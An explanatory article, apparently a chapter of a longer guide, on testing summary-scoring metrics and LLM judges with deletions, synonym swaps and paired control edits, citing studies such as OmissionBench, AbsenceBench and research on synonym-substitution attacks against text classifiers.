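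The content of the checklist mattered more than the choice of judge. In a test with reports on computer security, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the checklist, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. All the judges were Claude models, so other models might differ more. The checklist had a smaller effect on summaries that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with their source. A judge without a checklist passed 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones. With ten general checks, it passed 76.7% and caught 83.6%.

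Asgari and colleagues also asked language models to review and improve their checklists. Of the 186 checks that the models deleted in the security test, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had failed a correct report.

Checks can be redundant in the same way as sentences. If two checks catch the same flawed summary, each gets half the credit. A developer can safely delete either one, but deleting both lets the summary pass. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the credit after every accepted change. They also warn that a check with no credit may still be necessary, because the labeled texts may not include the flaw it is meant to catch.

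## Scorers that do not notice missing content

Deleting a sentence can leave a summary's score unchanged for at least three reasons. The sentence may have been unimportant, the rest of the summary may contain the same information, or the scorer may be unable to detect missing content.

Here is an invented summary of a news report:

> The city will replace all its lead water pipes by 2031. Until then, residents should run their taps for a minute before drinking. Work starts in the harbor district.

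Suppose the tester deletes the second sentence, with its advice about running the taps, and the score stays at 7.0. The tester can ask people who have read the report whether the summary is worse without the advice, to find out whether it matters. The score might also stay the same because the summary repeats the advice elsewhere, so the tester can look for other statements of it and delete them all together. This summary doesn't mention running the taps anywhere else.

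The remaining explanation is the scorer, which the tester can check by making the advice false instead of deleting it, for example by writing "Until then, residents can drink straight from their taps." If the score falls for false advice but not for missing advice, the scorer compares the summary's statements with the source but does not detect omissions. This is correct for a factuality metric but a defect in a scorer meant to measure completeness.

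### Building notes with one known error

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared missing and false content in clinical notes. Clinical notes summarize consultations, and some doctors now use AI systems called ambient scribes to draft them. The paper cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

Fox works at Composo, which builds evaluation tools for AI systems, and the study recommends a method developed there. Composo therefore has an interest in showing that ordinary LLM judges miss omissions. The researchers have released their benchmark, prompts and judge outputs, so others can check the results.

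The test needed notes from which a known fact was certainly missing. Notes that clinicians had written for two public sets of practice consultations were not reliable enough to serve as the complete versions. A model-based audit found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 of them, averaging about 11 per note in one set and 7 in the other. The researchers therefore worked from the transcripts:

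1. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and further model calls checked the list.
2. A model corrected the existing note to match the list, which produced the "clean" note.
3. A model found every place where the clean note stated each fact, and a second model checked its work.
4. The researchers removed, added or altered one fact, and two models from different companies checked the result.

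The first step worked well on consultations the researchers had written themselves, where the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed.

Deleting a sentence from a long summary often leaves its content elsewhere in the text. Of the 1,791 facts present in the clean notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. The researchers tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 of the edited notes passed the checks. In 29 of the failures the fact was still there in some form, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally, with some notes failing for both reasons.

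The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a version with one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. The main analysis used 495 pairs, including 293 with omissions. Of the 293 notes with omissions, 150 had no trace of the omitted fact, 86 kept a fragment of it, and 57 still stated it in full elsewhere.

### How eight judges scored the pairs

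All eight judge designs used the same model from OpenAI's GPT family, with reasoning switched off. They differed in what the prompt told the judge to check, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. A faithfulness judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while a completeness judge also checked whether anything important was missing.

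The researchers measured paired discrimination, which is

share of pairs in which the note with the error scores lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and so does one that gives every note the same score.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
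| Faithfulness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The gap is large in every row, but the faithfulness judges were not told to look for omissions, so 0.5 is the correct result for them on omissions. The evidence of a defect comes from the completeness judges, which scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on false content.

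Ties account for most of that weakness. When the completeness judge gave a single score from 0 to 10, the note with the omission scored lower in 27% of pairs, tied in 63% and scored higher in about 10%. With eight answers, the figures were 43%, 41% and 16%. In both cases, the note without the omission scored higher in about 73% of the pairs that did not tie. The judge was somewhat sensitive to missing facts, but far less than to false ones.

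Scorers did poorly on omissions partly because some of the removed facts were unimportant or still appeared elsewhere in the note. The best judge reached 0.68 on omissions of critical facts and 0.57 on peripheral ones. It reached 0.69 when no trace of the fact remained and 0.53 when the note still stated it elsewhere. Even the higher figures are far below the 0.94 it reached on false content.

One weakness of the comparison is that all the added and altered statements came from an earlier version of the benchmark. When the researchers kept only the newest omission pairs, the best judge's gap between false and missing content widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329.

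### Judging a note without its original

Paired discrimination, like any perturbation test, requires the original text, but a judge in ordinary use sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it. The best judge in the table flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The completeness judges that answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

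A scorer can pass a deletion test by lowering its score slightly every time a fact is removed, and still be useless for finding incomplete summaries. This is because notes get different scores for many reasons. Suppose unaltered notes score anywhere from 7 to 10. If removing a fact lowers one note from 9.0 to 8.5, the drop is clear when the two scores are compared, but a reader who sees only the 8.5 can't tell that a fact is missing.

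Changing the instructions helped only a little. The prompt for Composo's production judge said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not help. When it was replaced with an instruction to report omissions, the judge flagged 26% of the notes with an omission, up from 13%, and still flagged 12% of the clean notes. The researchers also used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better, but its gains disappeared on new consultations.

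### Other models and more reasoning

Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Paired discrimination was 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, and 0.95 and 0.96 on false content, so both designs still detected false content better than omissions. But on single notes, the Gemini completeness judge did much better than any of the GPT judges. It flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of the clean ones. Reasoning cannot be switched off in this model, so the improvement may come from reasoning, from the model itself or from both.

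Reasoning also helped the GPT model. On 131 omission pairs that the prompt search had not used, the completeness judge's score rose from 0.57 to 0.67 when it could reason at length. With a more detailed prompt, written by hand to catch omissions, the score barely rose, from 0.64 to 0.65. Reasoning did not close the gap between omissions and false content because results on false content improved too, although only 20 pairs tested false content.

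### Listing the facts and checking each one

The researchers got better results by replacing the broad question "Is anything missing?" with many narrow ones. In their pipeline, one model call lists the facts in the transcript, and a second removes weak entries and grades the importance of the rest, leaving about 38 per consultation. A third call checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones.

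One of GEPA's prompts does something similar in a single call by telling the judge to identify the important facts before it checks the note. The prompt performed poorly during the search, when the judge could not reason. With reasoning enabled and any score below 10 counted as a flag, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. It costs about a tenth as much per note as the pipeline, but the pipeline also identifies the missing fact when it flags a note.

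These totals combine kinds of omission that were detected at very different rates. The single prompt flagged 53% of the notes with no trace of the fact, 28% of those with a fragment, and 7% of those that still stated it elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of this last group. Fox and colleagues count these cases as failures because the surviving statement was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor might not look for it. In a short summary without headings, a judge would usually be right not to lower the score if the fact still appeared elsewhere.

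Most of the improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Adding a list of facts to an ordinary judge's prompt raised paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63, while the pipeline version that gave a verdict on every fact reached 0.79.

How a scorer combines those verdicts also matters. Average coverage of the listed facts was 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission, because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes an average. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a cutoff based on average coverage caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. A completeness score that averages over many facts will therefore respond weakly to a deletion, even if the scorer detects the missing fact.

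The pipeline has a built-in advantage because it looks for omissions much as the researchers created them. Fox and colleagues respond that a cruder fact-checking method with its own prompts did about as well in paired comparisons. A physician co-author also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without being told which had reached which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. No independent clinician has reviewed any of the judges' verdicts.

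Both methods need new thresholds for real notes. On notes from three commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85% of those with a confirmed omission and 44% of those with no confirmed error. The pipeline flagged 52% and 22%, respectively. Real notes leave out many more facts than the clean notes in the benchmark, and some of those omissions are reasonable. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32% and 5%.

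Even a judge that checks every fact needs a way to identify which facts belong in the summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, based this on clinicians' past summaries. They used records of 5,000 hospital admissions to train and test a model that predicts which sentences in a patient's record a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new AI-written summary, the model picks the 100 sentences from the record that are most likely to belong, and an LLM judge checks whether the summary covers each one.

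Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when an LLM had rated the importance of the sentences. The weakness of this approach is that if clinicians routinely leave out something important, the model will learn to treat it as unimportant.

### Why a gap may be hard to find

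Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, proposed that language models fail to notice missing content because of how they process text. They gave 14 models a document and a copy missing about 10% of its lines, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A simple program that compares the two versions would solve the task perfectly.

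The researchers scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few others. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did best, averaging 71%. Three of the models also did the reverse task of finding Harry Potter lines that the researchers had inserted into poems and code. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention causes the difference. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a removed line leaves nothing in the document to attend to. To test this, they put a marker at each gap. Average F1 rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but do not establish it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause.

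Replacing a sentence with a placeholder may reveal an omission that an LLM judge would otherwise miss. To test whether a judge detects missing content, a tester should therefore delete the sentence and join the text on either side.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues think long gaps are easier because a model can keep copying the original until it reaches a line that both versions share. If this also holds for summaries, deleting one sentence is a particularly hard test.

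People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted problems, with similar rates for omissions and errors of fact.

### Rebuilding a summary sentence by sentence

Cachola and colleagues tested completeness by adding content instead of removing it. They started from an empty text and restored summaries of scientific papers one sentence at a time, using 50 papers from each of four collections. They reported Spearman's rank correlation between the number of steps and the average score. This correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it always falls. They also reported the share of steps at which the score rose.

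| Scorer | Rank correlation | Share of steps with a rise |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.63 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.63 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B judge, relevance | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B judge, overall | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Prometheus-7B judge, relevance | −0.20 | 0.27 |
| Prometheus-7B judge, overall | −0.04 | 0.47 |

Prometheus-7B, a small model trained for grading, failed on every quality it rated. The Llama judge's scores moved in the right direction but rose at only a low share of steps, which Cachola and colleagues attribute to noise. Ties between successive scores are a better explanation. Nearly all the shares in this test are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that it had 15 steps. If a score rises only at the first step and then stays the same, its correlation over 15 steps is 0.42. A single rise at the last step would give the same figure, but a rise is far more likely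 at the first step, when the text goes from empty to one sentence.

The judge's relevance, consistency and informativeness scores each have a correlation of 0.42 and rise once. Its coherence, fluency and overall scores each have a correlation of 0.58 and rise twice, which is consistent with a score that stops changing after the second sentence. Fluency need not keep rising, but for relevance the judge was instructed to consider whether the summary captures all the key points. Its relevance scores seem to do little more than distinguish a summary with some text from an empty one.

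ROUGE scored partial summaries above complete ones, with a correlation of −0.63. A score that is lowest for the empty text, highest after one sentence and lower at each later step would have a correlation of −0.65, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L probably fell at most steps after the first sentence.

If ROUGE had compared each partial summary with the complete version of the same summary, the overlap would have grown with every added sentence. It did not, so either the reference was a different text or the set of papers in the average changed from step to step.

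A scorer can fail to notice missing content when the reference is a different summary of the same article. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cut words from the end of news summaries and compared the rest with ten other human summaries of the same article. The scores should have fallen steadily as the cuts got longer, but those of several metrics, including ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and the usual form of BERTScore, did not.

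BERTScore combines precision P, which measures how well the summary's words match the reference, with recall R, which measures how much of the reference the summary covers:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

In an experiment by He and colleagues, cutting the end of a summary lowered its BERTScore recall but raised its precision. They suspect that different summaries of an article begin more alike than they end, so the words that remain after a cut match the references better. For example, if precision rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while recall falls from 0.60 to 0.525, the F score stays at 0.60. The experiment predates the widespread use of LLM judges, but anyone who uses BERTScore to check completeness should still look at recall separately.

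### Unrelated sentences and changes in length

Cachola and colleagues also added up to five sentences from other papers to each summary. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell at every step, as they should. The Llama judge's relevance score correlated only weakly (−0.10) with the number of unrelated sentences, and its informativeness score rose with that number (0.85). Prometheus-7B's informativeness score also rose. A higher informativeness score from a judge is therefore poor evidence that a summary covers more of its source.

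In two further tests, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the summaries to make them longer or shorter without changing their content. Most of the scorers had correlations of 1 or −1, which Cachola and colleagues interpret as strong sensitivity to length. But every correlation in these tests is exactly 1, −1 or 0, or missing, and every match rate is 0 or 1, as one would expect if each test compared only two versions, the original and one rewrite.

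With two versions, any difference in score gives a correlation of 1 or −1, so the correlation shows the direction of the change but not its size. The match rate roughly indicates the size, because in these tests it is 1 when the score changed by less than 5% and 0 otherwise. Prometheus-7B's relevance score has a correlation of −1 for longer summaries but a match rate of 1, so the change was small. Many other scorers have a match rate of 0.

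Even the larger score changes may have little to do with length. The Llama judge's coherence, fluency, informativeness and overall scores rose both when the summaries got longer and when they got shorter, while ROUGE fell both times. If these scorers responded to length, lengthening and shortening the summaries should have moved the scores in opposite directions. The rewriting itself is a more likely cause. It changes words that matched the reference, which lowers ROUGE, and the Llama judge was grading text that the same model had written.

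### Which models the evidence covers

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Fox and colleagues used a GPT model, mostly without reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models in AbsenceBench date from early 2025 or earlier, and the two judges in Cachola and colleagues' study are weaker than the ones many developers use today.

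Newer judges probably detect more omissions, since both Gemini 3.1 Pro and additional reasoning improved the results on clinical notes. But they may not have closed the gap between detecting missing content and detecting false content, which persisted in both cases. Developers can test their own judges on OmissionBench, Fox and colleagues' public set of 500 pairs. Scoring each note separately would also help, because a judge that ranks the pairs correctly may still fail to identify incomplete notes.

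## How substitute words are chosen and what they change

Replacing one word with a synonym avoids most of the side effects of deleting a sentence, because the summary keeps its order, its approximate length and nearly all of its text. But the test assumes that the new word means the same as the old one and fits the sentence, and programs that choose synonyms often pick words that don't. Even a perfect synonym can change a score for several reasons, as with "rust" and "corrosion" in the bridge summary.

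### Where substitutes come from

WordNet groups words by sense, so a word with several senses belongs to several groups. A simple lookup returns synonyms for every sense. In an example from Chiang and Lee (2022), *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, only "commend" fits the sentence "I highly recommend it", but the lookup also returns "urge" and "advocate". Chiang and Lee used an automatic tool to classify 26,600 word substitutions that one program had made in news items using WordNet. About 20% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original word, and 75% belonged to a different sense. WordNet also lists only dictionary forms, so iScore can turn "repaired" into "fix".

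A program can instead pick substitutes from a word's nearest neighbors in an embedding space, where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. Antonyms such as "increase" and "decrease" often occur in the same contexts, so they can be neighbors. Counter-fitting adjusts the space to push antonyms apart, and Chiang and Lee found no antonyms among a word's 30 nearest neighbors in a counter-fitted space. But on average, only 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms of the word in any of its WordNet senses, and 1.6 were other forms of the word.

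Masked language models such as BERT can also suggest substitutes, but a word that fits the sentence can reverse its meaning, as "fell" does when it replaces "rose" in "The number of cases rose last year". Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, observed that hiding the word from the model produces suggestions that fit the sentence but may mean something else, while leaving it visible produces mostly synonyms and other forms of the same word. They therefore gave the model the original sentence followed by a copy with the word hidden. The model still suggested some antonyms and wrong forms, which they filtered out using WordNet.

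Chiang and Lee found even fewer WordNet synonyms among BERT's top 30 suggestions than among the embedding neighbors. These counts probably understate how many suggestions are usable, because Chiang and Lee used WordNet as the standard and did not have people check the remaining words. A tester who uses only the best suggestion should also get a better substitute than the average of the 30.

A large language model can consider the whole sentence and give the substitute the right ending, but it may also change other words, as GPT-4o did when it corrected typos in Reber and colleagues' film reviews. A tester can prevent this by asking the model for only the substitute and having a program insert it. The two versions should then differ in one word, apart from necessary adjustments such as "a" to "an".

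### One sentence looked up in WordNet

A student summarizing an article about sunbathing might write "Tanning beds cause skin cancer." The table sorts some of the substitutes that WordNet offers for each word. The entries for "bed" and "cause" come from Open English Wordnet, which continues the original database. The others come from websites that reproduce WordNet's entries: Litscape's *Definition of tanning*, Litscape's *Definition of cancer* and HyperDic's *skin*.

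| Word | Acceptable | Right sense, but nobody would write it | Wrong sense | Ungrammatical here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanning | None | None | whipping, flogging, bronze | None |
| beds | None | None | bottom, seam, layer | retire, turn in |
| cause | induce | do, make | stimulate, have, get | lawsuit, causal agent |
| skin | None | tegument, cutis | hide, pelt, peel | clamber, scramble |
| cancer | None | malignant neoplastic disease | Crab | None |

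The entries contain more than 70 substitutes, and only "induce" clearly works. "Bronze" is a synonym of the verb "tan", but replacing "Tanning" with its dictionary form produces "Bronze beds cause skin cancer", which is about beds made of metal. The substitutes for "beds" are also singular, so "seam" produces "Tanning seam cause skin cancer".

Even when a program identifies the correct sense of a word, it can choose a bad substitute. Open English Wordnet lists "induce" under a different sense of "cause", getting someone to do something. A program limited to synonyms for the sense used in this sentence would therefore reject "induce" and accept "do", producing "Tanning beds do skin cancer." Filtering by part of speech would help more, since it would remove "lawsuit" and "retire". Coscia and colleagues describe no check of sense or part of speech in iScore's synonym edit.

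### Older evidence that many swaps change the meaning

Most of the evidence on automatic synonym swaps comes from research on attacks, programs that replace words until a text classifier's output changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced one such attack, TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and claimed that it preserved meaning and grammar.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested this claim in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of another program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the changes than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one film review, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan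 character interaction". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most attack methods often produced unnatural language.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues then required much greater similarity between the old and new words and between the old and new sentences, and added the grammar checker as a filter. Meaning ratings rose to about 4. TextFooler had changed the classifier's answer on 85% to 95% of texts, depending on the dataset, but the stricter version changed it on only 5% to 15%. Much of the classifiers' apparent sensitivity to synonyms therefore seems to have come from words that were not synonyms. However, the stricter rules left the program fewer words to try, so some of the drop may come from rejecting good substitutes.

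*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports human ratings of single word swaps on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the swap preserves the meaning. The table shows the results for 100 swaps from each program, which raters saw with the surrounding words.

| Program | Source of substitutes | Average rating | Share rated above 5 |
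|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbors in a counter-fitted embedding space | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT, with a strict filter on sentence similarity | 1.85 | 3% |

When raters saw only the word pairs, 21% of the WordNet swaps passed, compared with 13% in context. This difference would be expected if many of the substitutes were synonyms for a different sense of the original word.

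The paper is better known for its estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. That figure is for whole texts, in which the programs often replaced many words. Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If each swap has a probability p of being valid, all i swaps in a text are valid with probability

pⁱ

so at 24% per swap, a text with two swaps has only about a 6% chance. For a test that replaces one word at a time, the rates in the table are more relevant.

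These figures are dated and do not describe swaps written by current LLMs. A careful tester should expect better results even from the same sources, because the programs that produced these figures searched for swaps that changed the classifier's answer. Hauser and colleagues note that all four attacks favored substitutes less similar to the original word. Choosing one substitute per word before scoring avoids this bias and the advantage that iScore's display gives to words with many synonyms.

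### Checking substitutes before scoring

There seems to be little published evidence on how often current LLMs write faithful single-word swaps. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) compared prompted LLMs with masked models, but it measured the results with BARTScore, an automatic scorer, because human lists of acceptable substitutes are subjective and incomplete. A word missing from such a list may still be acceptable. That objection is reasonable, but swaps that score well on one automatic scorer are a doubtful basis for testing another.

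Vladika et al. surveyed 21 colleagues, and 44% of answers favored their method's suggestions, compared with 33% for substitutes from human annotators. But the respondents chose the word they preferred, which is different from judging whether it preserves the meaning. The method also uses a masked language model, so the survey provides little evidence about substitutes chosen by LLMs.

*New Evaluation Paradigm for Lexical Simplification* (2025) used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, each prompted in two ways, to judge whether a substitute was simpler than the original word and kept the sentence's meaning. Human annotators saw these judgments but made the final decision. A tester could use a similar process with newer models, as long as the LLM judge under test does not also approve the substitutes.

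Automatic filters are a poor replacement for people. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity separated antonyms from true synonyms well, but was only slightly better than chance at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong one. Sentence similarity hardly distinguished true synonyms from antonyms, because the rest of the sentence stayed the same. BAE's results also show this weakness, as it had the strictest sentence filter of the four attacks but the lowest ratings. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the grammar checker LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

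The wording of the question to human raters also matters. Raters who are asked whether two long texts are similar will usually say yes if only a few words differ. Hauser and colleagues therefore recommend showing raters the passages that changed. For a summary test, raters should see both sentences with the new word highlighted and judge meaning and grammar separately, before anyone sees the score changes.

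### What a good synonym still changes

In one student summary that Coscia and colleagues reproduce, the second sentence begins "It can be dangerous to use a tanning bed". Replacing "dangerous" can change several things at once.

| What may change | Example | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "dangerous" becomes "grave", which Open English Wordnet lists as a synonym | Have people compare the two sentences |
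| Grammar | "dangerous" becomes "danger" | Correct the form and score again |
| Rarity | "dangerous" becomes "perilous" | Compare with a common synonym, such as "unsafe" |
| Formality | "dangerous" becomes "dicey" | Compare formal and informal synonyms that are about equally common |
| Length in tokens | A word that the scorer splits into three tokens replaces a one-token word | Choose substitutes with the same number of tokens |
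| Overlap with the source or reference | "unsafe" replaces "dangerous", which the article uses | Make the same swap in the source or reference |

Replacing a word with a rarer one often changes other properties too. Rare words tend to be longer and are less likely to occur in the source, and a language model is more likely to split them into several tokens. This makes the synonym patterns in the iScore scenario harder to interpret, because many of the more complex synonyms were probably also absent from the source.

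Changing the source is a good way to separate overlap from the other properties. In the example of the bridge summary, replacing "rust" with "corrosion" raised the score by 0.4. Suppose the newspaper wrote "corrosion". The tester changes that word to "rust" in the newspaper article and scores both summaries again. This time, "corrosion" lowers the summary's score by 0.2. If w is the effect of the word itself and o is the effect of matching the source, then

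w + o = 0.4
w − o = −0.2

so w is 0.1 and o is 0.3. Most of the original rise came from matching the newspaper's wording. The calculation assumes that w and o are the same with both versions of the article, and w still combines rarity, formality and length.

To isolate the effect of rarity, the tester can replace a word with a common synonym in one copy of the summary and a rare synonym in another, then compare the scores. Both synonyms should be absent from the source and have the same number of tokens. As another check, the tester can make replacements in both directions. If the scorer rewards rare words, replacing common words with rare ones should raise scores, and replacing rare words with common ones should lower them. If both replacements lower scores, the substitutions are probably damaging the text.

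It is hard to find a good match for every word, so a larger study can use regression instead. The tester records how much each swap changes the word's frequency, its number of tokens and its overlap with the source, and estimates the effect of each property on the score. This works only if the properties vary separately in some swaps. If every rare substitute is also absent from the source, for example, the tester cannot separate the effect of rarity from the effect of absence.

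### Two essay scorers that changed little

In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) replaced about a fifth of the words in student essays to test two neural scorers, SkipFlow and MANN. Both scorers agreed well with human graders, with weighted kappas of 0.76 and 0.78. To choose the words, the researchers used a method called integrated gradients to divide each essay's score among its words, then replaced the 10% with the highest attributions and the 10% with the lowest. Scores changed by an average of 4.8% for SkipFlow and 2.4% for MANN.

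If these are percentages of the score range, as elsewhere in the paper, 4.8% is about 1.4 points on a 30-point scale. Parekh and colleagues do not say whether rises and falls cancel out in the average. They also report one figure for both groups of words. Replacing words that raise the score could offset the effect of replacing words that lower it, so the result does not show how much either group matters.

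Small changes in score would be desirable if the new words meant the same as the old ones. A scorer that rates an essay's argument should give the same score whether a student writes "begin" or "start". Parekh and colleagues instead conclude that the scorers do not detect changes in meaning. In one of their examples, "This exercise requires agility" becomes a sentence about cleverness.

The choice of substitutes makes the favorable interpretation less plausible. The new words are labeled synonyms in the paper's table, but they were nearest neighbors in GloVe, an ordinary embedding space. For one essay question, the words with the highest attributions in MANN included "to", "of" and "are", which have no real synonyms. If a fifth of an essay's words were slightly wrong, a human grader would probably notice and might lower the score.

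The choice of GloVe also helps explain why SkipFlow's scores changed so little. SkipFlow represents words with GloVe embeddings, so substitutes chosen for having GloVe vectors close to those of the original words gave the scorer similar input. A WordNet synonym might have a more distant vector and change the score more, even if it preserved the meaning better.

Another test in the same study supports the view that the scores depended little on what the sentences meant. When Parekh and colleagues shuffled all the words in each essay, SkipFlow's scores changed by about 7% and MANN's by about 1%. Shuffling destroys the meaning of nearly every sentence, yet it affected MANN less than the new words did. MANN therefore seems to respond more to which words an essay contains than to how they fit together, so it is not quite indifferent to wording.

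A more informative test would make two versions of each summary, replacing the same words with human-approved synonyms in one and with unrelated words of similar frequency and length in the other. Stable scores with the synonyms would be a strength if scores fell with the unrelated words. If scores hardly changed in either version, the scorer would be insensitive to meaning.

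## Comparing edits that should matter with edits that should not

In a paired design, the tester makes two edits of similar size to the same summary, one that should not affect the score and one that should, and compares the score changes. For example, the tester might replace the same words once with approved synonyms and once with unrelated words. The harmless edit is a control, so a larger score change after the other edit is evidence that the scorer responds to meaning.

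One sentence in the bridge summary suits this test well: "Inspectors found rust in two of its steel supports." Replacing "found" with "discovered" should not affect a factuality metric. Replacing it with "feared" should lower the score, because the inspectors did find rust. Both edits change one verb in the same position. Four imaginary metrics might respond like this:

| Metric | Change after "discovered" | Change after "feared" | Likely explanation |
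|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores both edits |
| B | −0.8 | −0.8 | Reacts to any edit |
| C | −0.1 | −0.8 | Responds mainly to the changed fact |
| D | −0.8 | −0.1 | Responds mainly to the wording |

A tester who made only harmless edits would prefer A to C, although A may not respond to the text at all. Consequential edits alone would not let the tester tell B from C.

Chen and colleagues define two measures for judges that return verdicts:

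S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of consequential edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that never changes its verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that changes it after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless, yet the two scores average 0.5 for each, so Chen and colleagues always report S alongside R.

The cutoff that turns a judge's graded answer into a verdict can raise one measure while lowering the other. To make the comparison fair, each judge's cutoff was set to keep S at 0.90 or higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 then had an S of 0.92 and an R of 0.56, while Llama 4 Scout had an S of 0.98 and an R of 0.09. Testing only harmless edits would have ranked Llama higher, although Llama missed about nine in ten consequential edits. All seven judges were small or mid-size models, and there seem to be no published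 results of this kind for the leading models of late 2026.

The judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but after 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may" and 8.4% of edits that reordered a sentence without changing its meaning. A tester who tested only quantifier edits would therefore overestimate how well these judges notice a summary that overstates its source.

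Tests that increase the damage step by step also need a parallel series of harmless rewrites. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) introduced growing amounts of factual error into answers and scored them with the evaluation tool RAGAS, using GPT-4o-mini. The correlation between the level of error and the score was −0.87. A metric that lowered its score after any rewriting could produce a similar correlation.

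### Ramprasad and Wallace's tests of factuality metrics

Ramprasad and Wallace made the main early comparison of this kind for factuality metrics. They tested six metrics: the question-based QuestEval; the inference-based SummaC-Conv; the specially trained UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck; and ChatGPT-DA, a scoring prompt they ran on GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers first tested how well surface features could predict whether people had labeled a summary as accurate. They trained a small neural network on features such as the word pairs and names that a summary shares with its source, the proportion of new words, and the degree of compression. They then used the network's predictions to sort a separate set of summaries by difficulty. Summaries were easy if the network classified them correctly with high confidence, hard if it misclassified them with high confidence, and medium otherwise.

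All six metrics separated accurate from inaccurate summaries best on the easy cases and substantially worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined most, while UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA declined less. This suggests that the metrics use some of the same surface features as the network. But mislabeled summaries could also contribute to the drop. If a human rater wrongly marked an accurate summary as inaccurate, the network would probably predict the opposite label, and the summary would be counted as a hard case. A perfect metric would also rate the summary as accurate, and this would be counted as an error.

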